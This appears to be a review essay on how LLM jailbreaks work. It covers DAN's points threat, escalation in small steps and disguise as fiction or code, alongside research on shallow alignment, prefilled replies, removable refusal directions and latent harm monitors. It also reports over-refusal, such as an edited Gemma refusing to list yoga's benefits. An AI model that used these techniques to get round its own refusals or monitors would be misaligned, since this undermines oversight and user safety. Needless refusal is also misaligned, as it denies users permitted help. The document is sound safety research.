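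The character view makes some predictions of its own. A character who has no reason to help should refuse, however well the story hides the request. The character in Shen and colleagues' tests who wouldn't write campaign emails is an example. Nardo also predicted that a character described as having an IQ of 9,000 would make more mistakes than one described as smart, because absurd praise suggests bad fiction, where geniuses do stupid things to move the plot along.

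### Flattery, small steps and threats

The interviewee who wrote like a professor also imagined his reader as a diligent person, with perhaps a high school education, who couldn't ask him questions. He used this picture mainly to make his instructions clearer. Other people used theirs to pressure the model, by typing in capitals to sound urgent or describing an emergency in which somebody would get hurt unless it helped.

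One interviewee escalated his requests in small steps. He wanted a plan for turning the world into paper clips, based on a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal. He began by asking how to get more paper clips, and the model suggested building a factory and marketing the product. Then he asked about a thousand tons, and then a million. The model usually wouldn't explain how to convert all the matter on Earth until he had pushed it much further. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique when people use it on each other.

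The persuasion view doesn't require the model to have feelings. The paper-clip interviewee liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models", but noted that you had to gloss over how human it made them sound. A model trained on human writing could have learned how people respond to pleas and threats, and could respond in similar ways without feeling anything. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026) describes University of Pennsylvania research suggesting that many of the tactics that influence people may also work on models.

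The most famous threat was the points system in DAN 5.0. SessionGloomy gave the character 35 points, which he called tokens, and took away four for every refusal. The character would die when its points ran out, at the ninth refusal. He wrote that the system "seems to have a kind of effect of scaring DAN into submission". In another passage that Vice quotes, he put the word "fear" in quotation marks. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI* reported that the AI seemed to become more compliant as its points ran down, because it feared "dying".

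No program kept the score, and nothing would have happened to ChatGPT at zero. The threat existed only as text in the context. It could still have worked, but it is unclear whether it would have worked on the model or on the character. Tangermann quotes SessionGloomy as writing about scaring "DAN", while Know Your Meme quotes the same sentence with "ChatGPT" instead. If the threat works on the model, as in the persuasion view, it should work whatever character the model is playing. If it works because frightened characters in stories usually give in, a character who doesn't mind dying should be able to ignore it. If Tom's Guide was right about the points running down, refusals should be more common at 35 points than at three.

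In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Brandon Gorrell tried the system himself. ChatGPT readily played DAN, and at one point its replies seemed frightened, but it still wouldn't help him steal candy from a gas station. His attempt shows that a model can write frightened text and keep refusing, though one failure doesn't refute the persuasion view.

Accounts of DAN often conflated persuasion with playing a character. Pero called jailbreaking a type of hypnotism and wrote of backing the chatbot into a corner using roleplay. *Power at the Prompt* (2025), a master's dissertation from the University of Warwick, describes DAN as persuading the model to adopt another persona. Separating the effects of pressure and persona would require testing each without the other.

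### Spells and potions

One of Inie's interviewees described his techniques as a "pile of powders and potions" and said he had no idea what was in them. He wouldn't call them a toolbox, because people know what their tools do. In his Twitter group chats, people called prompts spells and models demons. He traced this to a running joke that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science.

He said that talking this way kept him honest and stopped him from "believing your own hype" about the models and what they can do. Someone who has found a wording that works, and has a convincing explanation for why, may stop looking for cases where it fails.

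Much of DAN's history supports this view. SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023, and by 7 February other users had posted DAN 6.0 and a short version called SAM. SessionGloomy soon suspected that OpenAI had weakened his prompt, because the model seemed less immersed in the role, but he couldn't confirm it. A change to the model, a new filter and bad luck would all have looked much the same to him. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content Guidelines* describes users' growing paranoia about OpenAI.

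The SAM prompt was a few lines long, and Tangermann called it a big hit. If a few lines were enough, much of the long DAN prompt may have done nothing. Believers in the points system had not published a comparison of DAN with and without the points. Gorrell found twice as many Reddit comments reporting that DAN 5.0 failed as reporting that it worked, and thought the whole thing felt like a "prototypical religious ritual".

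Still, some people were evidently good at this. The interviewee who wrote like a professor said he could make snap judgments about which techniques would work, and a red teamer couldn't think of a time when his team had failed to make a model misbehave. People can have a skill without being able to explain it. But if snap judgments really are better than guesses, the models must behave with some regularity that somebody could in principle work out. In that case, there is an explanation for why jailbreaks work, even if nobody knows it yet.

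The man with the potions said that you have to "summon the thing first and then will it to do something". The first prompts set the scene and the later ones give the orders. Apart from the talk of demons, his theory is close to the character view.

If the trial-and-error view is right, recipes should often fail on new models and new requests, and removing many of their ingredients should make no difference. People with a theory should also do no better than people who just keep trying.

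### A poem about raising the dead

One interviewee got a model to give him instructions for raising the dead by having it write a poem. The example is convenient because the instructions are harmless. Suppose a chatbot refuses when asked how to raise the dead, but describes the ritual when asked for a poem about a necromancer.

Someone with the layer view would say that the plain question looked like something forbidden and the poem looked like literature. On the character view, the necromancer knows the ritual, and breaking off to apologise would be out of place in a poem. A believer in persuasion might say that a poem is a small, playful favour, and that people often agree to things in fun that they would refuse if asked seriously. Someone who trusts only trial and error would ask how many times the user had tried the plain question.

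Small changes to the request would help to separate the first three views.

| Change | Layer view | Character view | Persuasion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the necromancer, but put the original blunt question into the poem | Refuses again | Still answers | Still answers |
| Keep the disguise, but make the narrator a priest who thinks the ritual is a sin | Still answers | Leaves out the ritual | Still answers |
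| Drop the poem and ask plainly, with an urgent plea | Still refuses | Still refuses | Answers more often |

Asking a plain question straight after the poem would better test the idea of a trapped self than leading up to the question in small steps. The chatbot should answer if the poem set something free, and refuse if the poem only disguised one request. Small steps would be a worse test because the persuasion and character views both predict that they will work, the first because the model has already gone along with so much and the second because its earlier answers are in the context.

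However, most developers would be happy for a chatbot to write a poem about a necromancer, so the model in this example may have answered a different and more acceptable request. Nor can anyone check whether the instructions are right. One of Inie's interviewees got around the difficulty of checking by writing the system prompt himself. He included an answer he knew and an order never to reveal it, so he could see at once whether a reply had given it away. But his method tests an operator's instruction, which the model may handle differently from a refusal it learned in safety training.

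To answer the sceptic, someone would have to send every version many times to several models, then do the same with other requests. If the predictions in one column of the table kept proving correct, that would be evidence against the trial-and-error view. Repeating a single prompt is not enough. Another interviewee described people who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get 12 toxic ones and announce that the model is 12% toxic, when they have only measured how it responds to that prompt.

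## Is refusal a layer that can be separated from the model?

If the layer view is right, safety training leaves most of a model unchanged, and undoing the training should restore the earlier model. Researchers can test this on models whose weights they have. Two papers from June 2024 seemed to confirm it, though later work has corrected both. One found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply, and the other found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in the activations.

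### The first few words of a reply

Refusals tend to start the same way. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to two small open models. The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma opened with "I am unable" 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. Llama's base version gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with the first words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Gemma's rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. The base models could already finish a refusal, because ordinary text contains many sentences that begin "I cannot" and go on to decline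 something. Safety training could therefore get much of its effect just by making those opening words more likely.

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version one token at a time. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability for the next token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the chat model gives them 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 1.76. D is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

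The researchers got harmful answers to the 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 and measured D at each token. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, where the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

Lowering the probability of a harmful answer's first word is an easy shortcut for training. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest given that word. If training cuts the first word's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the probability of the rest given that word stays the same.

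Ordinary training data does little to discourage the shortcut. People who write example replies don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. A model trained on ratings of its own replies soon begins nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely produces a bad beginning that training could penalize.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why most of the learning happens at the start of a refusal. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If a base model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a word in the middle a probability of 0.9, the penalty for the opening word is about 44 times as large. The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next word after a few tokens. In the Llama models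 tested, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the proof describes an exaggerated version of what happens.

### When a model has begun to agree

Many jailbreakers believed that a model that has begun to agree will continue, and shallow training gives them good reason to think so. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model produced harmful content much more often. The second row of the table shows the same model after extra training intended to deepen its refusals.

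| Tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| After deeper safety training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The belief is right as a tendency, but even when the researchers had written the first 40 tokens of the reply, the original model produced nothing harmful in 43% of cases. Most hobbyists couldn't write part of the reply, because someone typing into ChatGPT could only send requests. A person who leads up to a request over several messages gets a new reply each time, and safety training has the most effect on the first few words of each reply. The results therefore don't show that leading up to a request in small steps works.

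If a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply, that helps explain why regenerating the reply sometimes produces an answer instead. Sampling an unusual token at the start can be enough to change the rest of the reply.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) gave several models the first 25 tokens of harmful answers. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

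These refusal rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and a model can change course without using one. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that a phrase list caught only 36% of the refusals by a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Making refusals deeper

The deeper training in the table used 256 examples in which a reply starts to give harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. Ordinary training data doesn't contain such replies because nobody would naturally write them. The deeper training barely affected the model's usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's replies 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

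But the examples all broke off within the first 100 tokens, and the training had moved the point of failure to later in the reply. When Zhang and colleagues gave models trained this way harmful answers that were already 500 tokens long, the models refused only about 40% of the time.

Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the right way to think about the problem, because they could divert a model into a harmful answer even when it was well into a refusal. A language model tends to continue whatever text comes before, at any point in the reply, so they want training to teach recovery throughout.

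Other work suggests that training can affect more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages and measures how strongly it suppresses the words of unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average effect was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before committing to a reply. The training mostly changes this assessment, especially around the point of decision, rather than the first words the user sees.

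Some researchers have also begun teaching safety from the start of training, which undercuts the layer view's argument from the order of training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, then adding these to the text from which the model first learns language. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models that learned to reflect on safety during this first stage. In one jailbreak test, they gave harmful completions 2.9% or 1.0% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 9.9% for a model that had learned from ordinary text. The models had no later safety training, so a final layer can't explain the difference.

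This approach can also make a model too cautious. *Beyond Safe Data* describes an earlier model, SafeLM, that refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespeare's style because it treated the style as inappropriate.

### The refusal direction

In the other 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied the internal activations of 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. They took the activations from the last few tokens before the reply, when the model has read the whole request.

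Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show how the direction works as a score. Suppose the harmful average is (6, 3) and the harmless average is (2, 0). The difference is (4, 3). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activations (5, 2) scores

0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

The average harmful request scores 6.6 and the average harmless one 1.6. A request that scores 5.2 is closer to the harmful average, so we would expect the model to refuse it.

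A high score could accompany refusals without causing them, so Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the activations. Removing the direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous, and its output described a list of present continuous verbs as "illegal and unethical".

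This is strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The two sets of requests differed in harmfulness as well as in whether the models refused them, and the researchers acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also warn that the result may not apply to larger or proprietary models.

In the Llama 2 models, some of the protection came from text in the context rather than from the direction. A system prompt with safety instructions made the edited Llama 2 models much less likely to give harmful answers, though the same instructions had little effect on Qwen models.

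### More directions than one

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that the earlier paper's title, which had become a convenient summary of how refusal works, was too simple. They started with a random direction instead of subtracting averages, and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them without changing replies to harmless requests. They found whole regions of directions that control refusal. These regions are cones, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions also works, as long as none has a negative weight. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

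Several directions could still reflect one mechanism. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later steps of the computation mix them. The researchers therefore looked for directions where removing one left the strength of the others unchanged. They found several, each with some control over refusal, and removing more of them together had a larger effect. They used the same target replies in each search, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

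*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these kinds were clearly different. In one model, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

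But strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at about the same rate for each direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that it should turn down for other reasons.

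The layer view is more plausible than the number of directions would suggest. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that several directions don't give a model a backup, since losing one was enough to make refusals collapse in the four models they checked. They compare this to a safety system that fails open, like a lock that releases when the power goes out. All six kinds of jailbreak prompt they tested, including hand-written ones, weakened this direction.

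They then trained models to have backup ways of refusing. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. With all ten directions removed, a Llama 3 model trained this way gave harmful answers only 1% of the time. When they blocked only the latest direction in each round, the final model gave harmful answers 97% of the time with all ten removed.

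The method made some models answer fewer harmless requests that only sound harmful. Llama 2 went from answering 72% of them to 46%, while Llama 3 went from 98% to 92%. The largest model in the experiment had 14 billion weights. Still, the experiment shows that training can make refusals much harder to remove.

### Refusals in written reasoning

The question is more complicated for models that reason in writing before they answer. Yang and colleagues studied one, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 100 harmful requests that it always refused, then pushed its activations away from refusal under different conditions.

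The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning was kept, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it could write new reasoning while its activations were being changed. When the unaltered model was given that new reasoning, it complied with 48%.

So this model's refusals depended partly on its activations and partly on text it had just written. That is closer to the character view, in which a model's earlier words shape what comes next, than to the view of refusal as a barrier in front of the model. The researchers tested only this model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning made the difference.

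### Learned refusals and outside filters

SessionGloomy, who wrote DAN 5.0, said he wanted to bypass OpenAI's "filters", which could have meant separate classifiers or the refusals the model itself had learned.

Zhang and colleagues took harmful answers that were already 500 tokens long and recorded how often Gemma 2 stopped, with and without deeper training, and how often two separate classifiers flagged the same text. The ranges cover four sets of requests.

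| What had to stop the reply | Share refused or blocked |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, usual training | 0–1.3% |
| Gemma 2, deeper safety training | 47–61% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta's classifier) | 91–95% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM's classifier) | 96–99.6% |

A classifier does well here because it only has to judge the text, while the model has to continue it. Once an answer has begun, the model is less likely to refuse, but the classifier has more text to judge. Hobbyists who talked about getting a model to agree were therefore describing a different problem from those who talked about slipping something past a filter, even if both groups called the obstacle a filter.

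Classifiers also have weaknesses. In a general knowledge test, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 13% of the questions, while Gemma refused only 0.2%. According to Zhang and colleagues, a classifier may also be too slow to block a harmful reply before the user has read it. A reply that appears and then vanishes, as sometimes happens in DeepSeek's app, is therefore a good sign of a filter outside the model.

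The distinction between the model and a separate layer can blur. Zhang and colleagues also built a small detector that reads the model's activations, and it caught nearly all the harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens. The detector is separate from the model but relies on information inside it. Gemma's activations evidently still indicated that the text was harmful while Gemma kept writing it.

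### What is left without the refusals

Refusal can fairly be called "thin" in many models with the usual safety training. That training mostly affects the start of a reply, and removing one direction from the model's internal representations can be enough to undo it. Further training can also weaken refusal unintentionally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 cases in which researchers gave a safety-trained model further training on harmless material. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

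Removing refusal by editing a model's activations or weights requires access that ChatGPT's users never had. A jailbreak prompt may weaken the refusal direction while the model processes that prompt, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the training still applies in the next conversation.

Refusal is not always the first behaviour a model loses when parts of it are removed. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed some of the computational steps, also called layers, from two ordinary models. Both lost the ability to answer before they lost the ability to refuse. In a model that runs the same steps several times over, reducing the number of repetitions removed refusals before it removed the ability to answer.

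If refusal is a separate layer, removing it should also leave the model as capable as before. Arditi and colleagues found this mostly true. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the edited models scored on average less than one percentage point below the originals, and their replies to ordinary requests were often identical.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, on which all 13 edited models scored between one and six points lower. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 rejected the premise. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but suggested reasons for a cover-up. Some of the drop came from the editing method, since Wollschläger and colleagues reduced it by about 40% by choosing directions more carefully. Even so, people who hoped an unrestricted model would tell them the truth got one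 that was slightly more likely to accept a false premise.

Making a model willing to answer also doesn't make it competent. After the edit, a small Gemma model stopped refusing to explain how to make a bomb, but it described something closer to a bath bomb, with optional food colouring.

The edited model still follows instructions like an assistant because it keeps everything else it learned in the later stage of training, so the edit doesn't uncover the earlier base model. The training stages also aren't cleanly separate. When Arditi and colleagues checked four base models, the refusal direction was already more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, although base models don't refuse. Safety training seems to have attached a new response to a distinction the model could already make.

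The phrase "an unrestricted model underneath" is right about the knowledge, which stays in the weights, but misleading about the model. Editing out refusal leaves the same assistant without most of its refusals, and it may not describe itself accurately. The researchers showed a Llama 3 model edited this way five requests and asked which ones it would reject. It picked the same three as the original model, including a request for Molotov cocktail instructions, even though it now refused almost nothing. It said it would reject the Molotov request because it was a factual question and not a request for a creative response.

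## Does a disguised request hide its harm from the model?

On the layer view, a disguise works because the part of the system that refuses fails to recognise the request as harmful. On the rival account, the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. A user could not tell the two apart from the chat alone. "Recognise" here means only that the model's activations on the disguised request resemble its activations on openly harmful ones. Base models seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without refusing, so recognition without refusal is at least possible.

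### Two ways for safety training to fail

Much of the later research starts from two causes of failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*. They called the first "competing objectives". A chatbot has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse some requests, and a jailbreak can set these against each other. For example, a prompt might tell the model to open its reply with cheerful agreement. The model has been trained to follow harmless-looking instructions like that one, and once its reply begins with agreement, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

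The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. GPT-4 answered one when asked plainly, seven when told to open with agreement, and two when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered eight when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when the rules were reversed to invite apologies. Extra instructions alone therefore don't explain the increase.

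The second cause is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can read forms of text in which it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues used a standard text encoding for both request and reply, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 12. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. They concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a classifier can't flag harmful content in an encoding it can't read.

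Mismatched generalisation is close to the hobbyists' belief that disguising a request works. But they often pictured a filter searching for forbidden requests, whereas on this account the model has not learned to refuse text in the disguised form. Competing objectives partly resembles the persuasion view, since one demand can outweigh another, and partly the character view, since the model continues the text in the direction it has taken. DAN combined a dense set of instructions with a fixed opening for the reply.

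Neither cause settles whether the model recognises the harm. It might miss the harm in a request with an odd format, or recognise it and still not refuse. Wei and colleagues couldn't check which, because the weights of GPT-4 and Claude weren't public. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why a model that resists several disguises separately may still fail when they are combined.

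### Harm and refusal at different points in the prompt

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between a user's request and the reply to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens. The researchers therefore compared the models' activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token before the reply.

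The informative cases were requests without a jailbreak that the model handled wrongly. When it answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the request still resembled those of other harmful requests, but just before the reply it resembled those of requests the model answers. When it wrongly refused a harmless request, the representation resembled those of other harmless requests at the end of the request and those of refused requests just before the reply. The representation therefore seemed to track harm at the first point and refusal at the second.

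Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first point gives a harm direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two represent different things.

The researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. For a request to make a cake, the model outputs "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

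A reader of the team's LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing to answer, and suggested that the "refusal direction" may just make words typical of refusals more likely. The researchers agreed that it may be this shallow, and called it an interesting question whether models represent declining to answer at all. The objection is about what the refusal direction represents, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for a separate harm direction.

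Zhao and colleagues then took both readings on jailbreak prompts. The refusal reading was low overall, but the harm reading stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak, as the rival account predicts. They used the harm reading to build a detector, Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. On jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2 using persuasive arguments, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3.

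### When the harm reading falls

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), found nearly the reverse. It combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and tested them on four small models: two versions of Vicuna, one of Qwen and one of MPT. The researchers built a harm direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks scored much lower on this direction than the same requests without a jailbreak.

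Part of the disagreement probably comes from where Ball and colleagues measured. They took their main reading at the tag that closes the user's instruction, where, as they acknowledge, Arditi's group had linked activations to refusal. They checked their direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but either a harm direction or a refusal direction would have done that. When they averaged over the whole request, the drop was smaller in every model but MPT. Some of the apparent loss of perceived harm may therefore have been a loss of refusal.

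A larger drop in the harm reading also didn't reliably mean a more successful jailbreak. The reading fell most when the request was buried among unrelated tasks or placed in a set of writing exercises that included poems, but the writing exercises worked on only 33% of requests to the larger Vicuna. On Qwen, a persona with no morals lowered the reading much less and worked 97% of the time. This suggests that hiding the harm doesn't fully explain why these jailbreaks work.

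Ball and colleagues found signs that different types of jailbreak have something in common. For each type, they computed the average change it made to the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other types. Among jailbreaks that had all worked before, the average success rate fell to 14% or less, and often to zero. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size left the rate between 57% and 71%.

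Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion after studying 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods. They trained small programs called probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the jailbreak would succeed. With successes and failures equally common, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the others. On a method left out of training, the probes' average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many did worse than guessing.

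The two findings are compatible, because restoring refusal can stop many jailbreaks even if each had weakened it in a different way. Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change activations, which made models comply more or less often, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. But the probes transferred badly between jailbreaks, which counts against any hobbyist theory that one secret explains them all.

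### Personas, rewriting and code

The answer depends partly on the type of disguise. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types of successful jailbreak: DAN, requests that another program had reworded until they worked, and requests hidden in computer code. They took harm and refusal readings before the reply, as Zhao's team had, then measured harm again over its first 32 tokens. The table shows the pattern in a Llama 3.1 model, and a Qwen model showed a similar one.

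| Disguise | Harm, at the end of the request | Refusal, just before the reply | Harm, during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Reworded request | Low | High | High |
| Computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN didn't hide the harm, so the people who described it as slipping past a filter were wrong, at least about this model. Their description fits the code prompt much better, because that prompt looked almost harmless in the model's activations. The reworded requests are odd because the model complied with them despite their high refusal reading, so a high reading doesn't guarantee a refusal.

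The last column shows that even when the request had looked harmless, the activations showed signs of harm once the model was writing the answer. But earlier experiments on partly written replies found that a model usually continues an answer it has already started.

If models often recognize a disguised request as harmful but still don't refuse it, connecting recognition to refusal should make jailbreaks less effective. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests would raise the internal readings of both together, before and during the reply. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell by more than three quarters. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from those.

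Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found the same separation with role play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, put both inside the same role play, and scored how much of the usual difference between their activations remained, with 1 meaning all of it. In three models, when role play turned a refusal into some other reply, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30.

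Adding the missing difference back brought refusals up to 100% in the best settings, but the researchers chose those settings using the same requests they tested, which inflates the result. In later tests on new requests, a related edit also restored refusals, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. Changing the activations at the start of the reply clearly affects refusal, but this edit did not reliably make the models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

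Some jailbreaks work without disguising the request. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied models that accept pictures as well as text. Adding a blank image to openly harmful requests raised the success rate on one model, LLaVA, by 28%. The activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. The warnings are weaker evidence than the activations that the model recognised the harm in the request, since it might do so only after it has begun to write. Wei's team kept the harmful words in the text, whereas earlier researchers, who concluded that images stop such models from recognising harm, had removed those words and shown the harm only in the picture.

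### A harder test of the harm reading

These results depend on the harm reading being a good measure of harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They agreed with Zhao's team that harm and refusal are separate. Their best evidence came from prompts that one model refused and another answered. On these prompts, a reading should differ between the two models only if it follows each model's own decision rather than the request. On a scale where 0 means no link to the model's own decision, Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct estimate of the model's chance of refusing scored 0.45.

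But the harm reading did badly on rewritten prompts. The test set had 2,248 of them, including harmful requests in slang or technical terms, harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding argument attached, and harmless requests with an alarming word or two. Latent Guard had been almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt. On these, it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. More training examples raised this to 65%. A simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words reached 75% with the same examples.

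Latent Guard also did worse than the models it was meant to back up. With its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the models' own refusals did, it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

The findings conflict most sharply on persuasive prompts. Zhao and colleagues found Latent Guard far better than Llama Guard 3 on these prompts, but Mishra and colleagues found it worse in all 15 models. One likely reason is that a detector catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall, including harmless ones. When the researchers put the same kinds of jailbreak wording around harmful and harmless requests and kept Latent Guard's original threshold, it did little better than chance at telling them apart.

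More training examples nearly fixed Latent Guard's problem with slang and other surface changes, but not its problem with persuasion. The information about harm was still in the activations for persuasive prompts, but Latent Guard's simple comparison of averages missed it. A probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class, reading the same point in the prompt, removed the loss caused by persuasion and beat a text-only classifier trained on the same examples by 11 percentage points on those prompts. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the information influenced the model's replies.

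Current evidence suggests that, before the model begins its reply, code is the disguise that best hides a request's harm. Rewording can also hide the harm, while personas mostly leave it visible. It is unclear whether persuasion hides it, because the result depends on how researchers measure it.

Some disguises that seem to work may not have produced a harmful answer. Mishra and colleagues had outside reviewers check 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers because they contained none of the phrases on a list of common refusals. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals in different words.

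### Separating the goal from the framing

Another way to catch a disguised request is to look for the disguise. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) treats a prompt as a goal plus a framing. The goal might be to cheat in an online exam, and the framing might be a film script in which a character does it. The distinction comes from research on people, who respond differently to the same odds when they are described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

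In their account, a model complies when

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

Here r and b are the rewards and penalties of the task, F is the framing, ω(F) is the weight that the framing gives to each consideration, and U is a threshold. Suppose an answer scores +4 for helpfulness and −5 for danger, and the threshold is zero. With weights of 0.5 each, the total is −0.5 and the model refuses. If a fictional framing changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 1.3 and the model complies, although the goal and its dangers are the same. The equation expresses the idea of competing objectives, but the researchers assumed that models behave this way rather than finding it in the activations.

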